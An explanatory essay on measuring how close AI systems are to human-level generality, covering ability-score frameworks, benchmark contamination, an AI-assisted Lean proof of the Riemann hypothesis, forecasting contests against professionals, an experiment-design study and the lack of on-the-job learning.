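In the history of AI, matching people at one function usually hasn't led to matching them at the rest. Chess programs have become far stronger since Deep Blue, but only at chess. Language models are the exception. They began with one task, predicting the next word, and by late 2026 they could help prove famous theorems, design experiments and forecast world events about as well as leading specialists. How close this brings them to human-level AI depends on how one measures generality.

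### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score from 0 to 100 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and grouping together those on which the same people tend to do well. Each of ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, divided among narrower skills. An assessor gives adapted versions of the human tests to a model and judges which skills the model has.

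They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
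| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total doubled in about two years, but not only because of scale. Of the 30 points gained, 10 came from seeing and hearing, which the researchers judged GPT-4 unable to do at all. Another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning, where the new training on checkable problems probably helped a lot.

Long-term memory storage stayed at zero. Its tests include recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day and summarising the end of a story draft from the day before. The zero could mean that the design lacks a necessary part, but GPT-4 also scored zero in on-the-spot reasoning, so a zero can be temporary.

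Adding up the ten scores can also mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model with no long-term storage could score 90 and yet behave like a person with amnesia. One alternative is to multiply the ten scores, as fractions of 10, and take the tenth root. GPT-5 then gets 0, because it scored 0 for storage. One more point for storage would raise its ordinary total only from 57 to 58, but would raise the alternative score from 0 to about 49 percent. Neither method is obviously right, which is a good reason to look at the separate abilities instead.

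These scores are also more than a year old. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which GPT-4 scored 126, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 in December 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. General performance has therefore kept improving since GPT-5, but a combined index can't show whether the score for long-term storage is still zero.

### Which people, and which tests

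In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proposed a more demanding procedure. They also listed ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). Evaluators would keep the tests private, have outsiders audit them, and give the same tests to a large sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Each system's profile would show the share of these adults it outperforms on each faculty. The team deliberately judges what a system can do, not how it does it, which is the behavioural sense of reproducing a function. They published no scores for real systems, and noted that good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition were still scarce.

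Most people would not beat the median person on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is larger.

Employers, however, hire specialists rather than average adults. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, under an earlier DeepMind framework a system is "competent AGI" if it beats half of the people skilled at each task, across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The framework's 2025 update placed AI one level lower, at "emerging".

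Human tests also may not measure the same things in machines as in people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a standard procedure makes a test repeatable but doesn't establish that it measures the same thing in both. For example, a person who can repeat 50 random digits has a remarkable memory, but a program that does so may have shown only that it can copy text.

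The correlation between different AI abilities does favour the scale argument. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac of 591 language models and 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a single general factor accounted for much of the variation. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the study as evidence that many abilities rise with training computation. If more computation improves many abilities together, it is more plausible that it would improve others too.

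But this method can't detect an ability that every model lacks. A test on which all 591 models scored zero wouldn't correlate with any other test, so the general factor would look just as strong. Ilić and Gignac also found narrower factors, but these had no clear interpretation, so the human list of abilities may not accurately describe what language models can do.

### Leaked answers and broken tests

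Besides making their mathematical argument, Landgrebe and Smith also think benchmark scores are poor evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which the best models scored about 80 percent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. OpenAI's staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model repeatedly failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

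Some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which made models look worse than they were, while leaked solutions made them look better. Leading models scored only about 23 percent on SWE-bench Pro, which uses private code, at its release. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its problems are also longer and harder, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of leaks alone.

Researchers have reported similar problems with other tests. Some commercial models could guess wrong options that had been hidden from them in multiple-choice questions, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions in training. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Even if ten versions are equally good, chance alone will put the highest score about one and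 a half standard deviations above their average.

Landgrebe and Smith connect these problems to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They concede that a broken test doesn't show that an ability is missing. But they predict that tests with unseen material will show that machines are unintelligent, because in their view machines can't cope with material they weren't trained on. By December 2026 there were good ways to check this prediction.

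### Problems nobody had solved

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude, the company's AI model, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Apart from the negative even integers, every number at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. This limits how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from a simple estimate.

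The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and that other programs then checked the proof. People had written that statement before the proof existed, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes, so nobody could have adjusted it afterwards to suit the proof. There was also no leaked solution for Claude to remember.

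Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, choosing which directions to explore while Claude proposed and developed arguments. By his own account, Claude far surpassed him near the end. The proof is therefore excellent evidence of what the model can contribute to research, but weaker evidence that it could have chosen a promising approach by itself.

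The proof is also in a field that suits AI unusually well. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Landgrebe and Smith could add that mathematics follows explicit rules, whereas their argument is about open and changing environments.

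Practical software work is a little closer to such environments. Genewein and colleagues list a project in which AI converted Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. But forecasting tests Landgrebe and Smith's prediction better, because nobody can leak the outcome of an event that hasn't happened, and the events come from the changing world that Landgrebe and Smith say machines can't handle.

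### A tie with professional forecasters

The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests between professional forecasters and bots, programs that people build around language models. Metaculus reports that in the spring season, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. One question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. The professionals' lead had been 20 points a year earlier and 1.25 in the spring of 2026.

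A statistical tie doesn't prove that the teams are equal, since questions vary so much that a modest difference could go unnoticed. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. The bots' result depended on selecting the best ones, as a team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind the professionals.

Other evidence makes a fluke unlikely. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a different test, against people with outstanding forecasting records. Robert de Neufville, who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best forecasters, has changed his mind. He now works with an AI forecasting company, so he isn't neutral, but his *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) cites rankings that anyone can check.

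These results are strong evidence against the prediction that machines will fail on anything new. They don't refute Landgrebe and Smith's wider claim that no machine will ever match people at everything, because forecasting is one kind of task. But forecasting requires judgement about politics, business and technology, and nobody trained a separate network for each subject.

### Choosing experiments

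Research also takes judgement that is hard to test with an exam. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. They wrote eight new AI research problems, such as selecting training data, and kept them private to prevent leaks.

The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second AI, the same in every run, writes the code, carries out the experiment on one H100 chip and reports the results. The model then chooses the next experiment, and so on until it has used 40 hours of chip time or five days have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, who worked under the same limits and couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best expert attempt on each problem served as the standard.

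They measured efficiency with the ratio

expert's computing time / model's computing time

for reaching the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the ratio is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282, including the computing, while the experts' cost $9,123.

The advantage may depend on having a clear goal. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring formula and the data for checking progress on four of the problems, the score of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts never attempted the vaguer versions, so they might have done worse too. Models also did less to rule out luck than the strongest experts, who first measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that.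 Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

None of the 540 model solutions Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. Most tuned a standard method or combined published ones. This could indicate a deeper limit, though the experts' solutions contained no new components either. Of those, 20 percent tuned a standard method, 72 percent combined published methods and 8 percent modified an existing component. Forty hours of computing may be too little for invention, or these problems may not require it. The Riemann hypothesis was a harder test of originality. Months before it was proved, the mathematician Terence Tao had said a proof would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

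Part of a researcher's job is to recognise which problems are worth solving. TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can do this, because Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems.

### Learning on the job

A language model doesn't get better at a job simply by doing it, because its parameters stay fixed after training. Updating them after each day's work would be risky. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a network stores what it learns across the same connections, so teaching it something new can erase what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Brains reduce this problem by using more than one system. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes more slowly.

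In early 2026 there was some optimism about getting AI to learn on the job. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted a satisfying solution that year. But in June, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel still described this as a future breakthrough.

Patel also sets out the best case for thinking that no breakthrough is necessary. Models can already learn from whatever is in their context window, the text and other material they can take into account at once. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. If a window could hold six months of experience, the model might learn the job without changing its parameters at all. At three tokens a second, 1,000 working hours of text come to

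3 × 3,600 × 1,000 ≈ 11 million tokens

or 11 windows of a million tokens each. Video would take up far more room.

Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2025 that long context windows cover up models' missing long-term memory, and that this approach is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. That now looks too pessimistic. In TasteVal, where models could keep notes and work for up to five days, 43 percent of Claude Fable 5.1's runs were still improving their solution after 30 hours of computing, compared with 21 percent of GPT-5's. But a research problem with a fixed goal is easier to document in notes than the habits of a particular workplace. Better use of notes and longer windows could make long-term memory less important, but models would still lack it.

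Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik think the design of AI systems has to change. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* (2026) describes their proposal to combine learning from observation with learning from action, using a controller that switches between them. They consider this closer to how children learn. If they are right, larger versions of today's models would still depend on engineers to retrain them.

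Patel describes another weakness that is harder to blame on memory. As of June 2026, models were improving much more slowly at using ordinary computer programs than at writing code, even though success at a task like placing an online order is easy to check. He thinks much of the reason is that computer use is harder to practice. A company can give a thousand copies of a model the same coding problem in identical simulated environments, but Amazon would block a thousand bots that kept trying its checkout page. Companies build imitation websites instead, which takes a lot of work. If a model needs a new one for each kind of task, that fits Beren Millidge's view that people are supplying abilities one at a time.

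These measurements mostly exclude physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch, and Genewein and colleagues leave robotics out of their forecasts. Since human-level AI concerns only intellectual work, a system could qualify without any physical skill. But the two can't always be separated, because a surgeon or a laboratory scientist often has to think and use their hands at the same time.

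### Ability from human text

Developers trained the systems behind these results on human writing, and then on tasks with answers that a program or a person can check, without copying a brain. The best-tested copy of brain circuitry reproduces two of a fly's reflexes. If general ability came from reproducing brain functions, more faithful copies of the brain should be closer to it, but these systems are far ahead of them.

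A supporter of brain emulation could fairly reply that companies have spent far more on language models, so the two approaches have never had an equal chance. This is a reason to think emulation could still lead to human-level AI, but language models succeeded without it.

Human text better explains why language models became so broad. It contains the results of nearly every kind of intellectual work, from legal arguments to recipes, so a model that learns to predict it has to learn something about each. A chess program learns only from chess. Training on human text would also explain some of the gaps in what language models can do. People write down their conclusions far more often than they describe how they got better at a job over six months, and the training text doesn't include what a user told the model yesterday.

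Text can't fully explain what models can do, because nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Training on problems with checkable answers seems to have helped models go beyond their written sources in mathematics and programming. The evidence is weakest for work that has neither a good written record nor a quick way to check the result, such as managing a company through a difficult year.

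A forecaster can therefore argue that human-level AI is mainly a matter of scale without assuming that software reproduces brain functions, by pointing to the growing range of intellectual work that one kind of software does. The argument would be stronger if long-term storage improved in larger models of the same design. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest another possible solution, a separate module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience. If storage improves only after engineers add something like that, the missing ability will have come from a new design.
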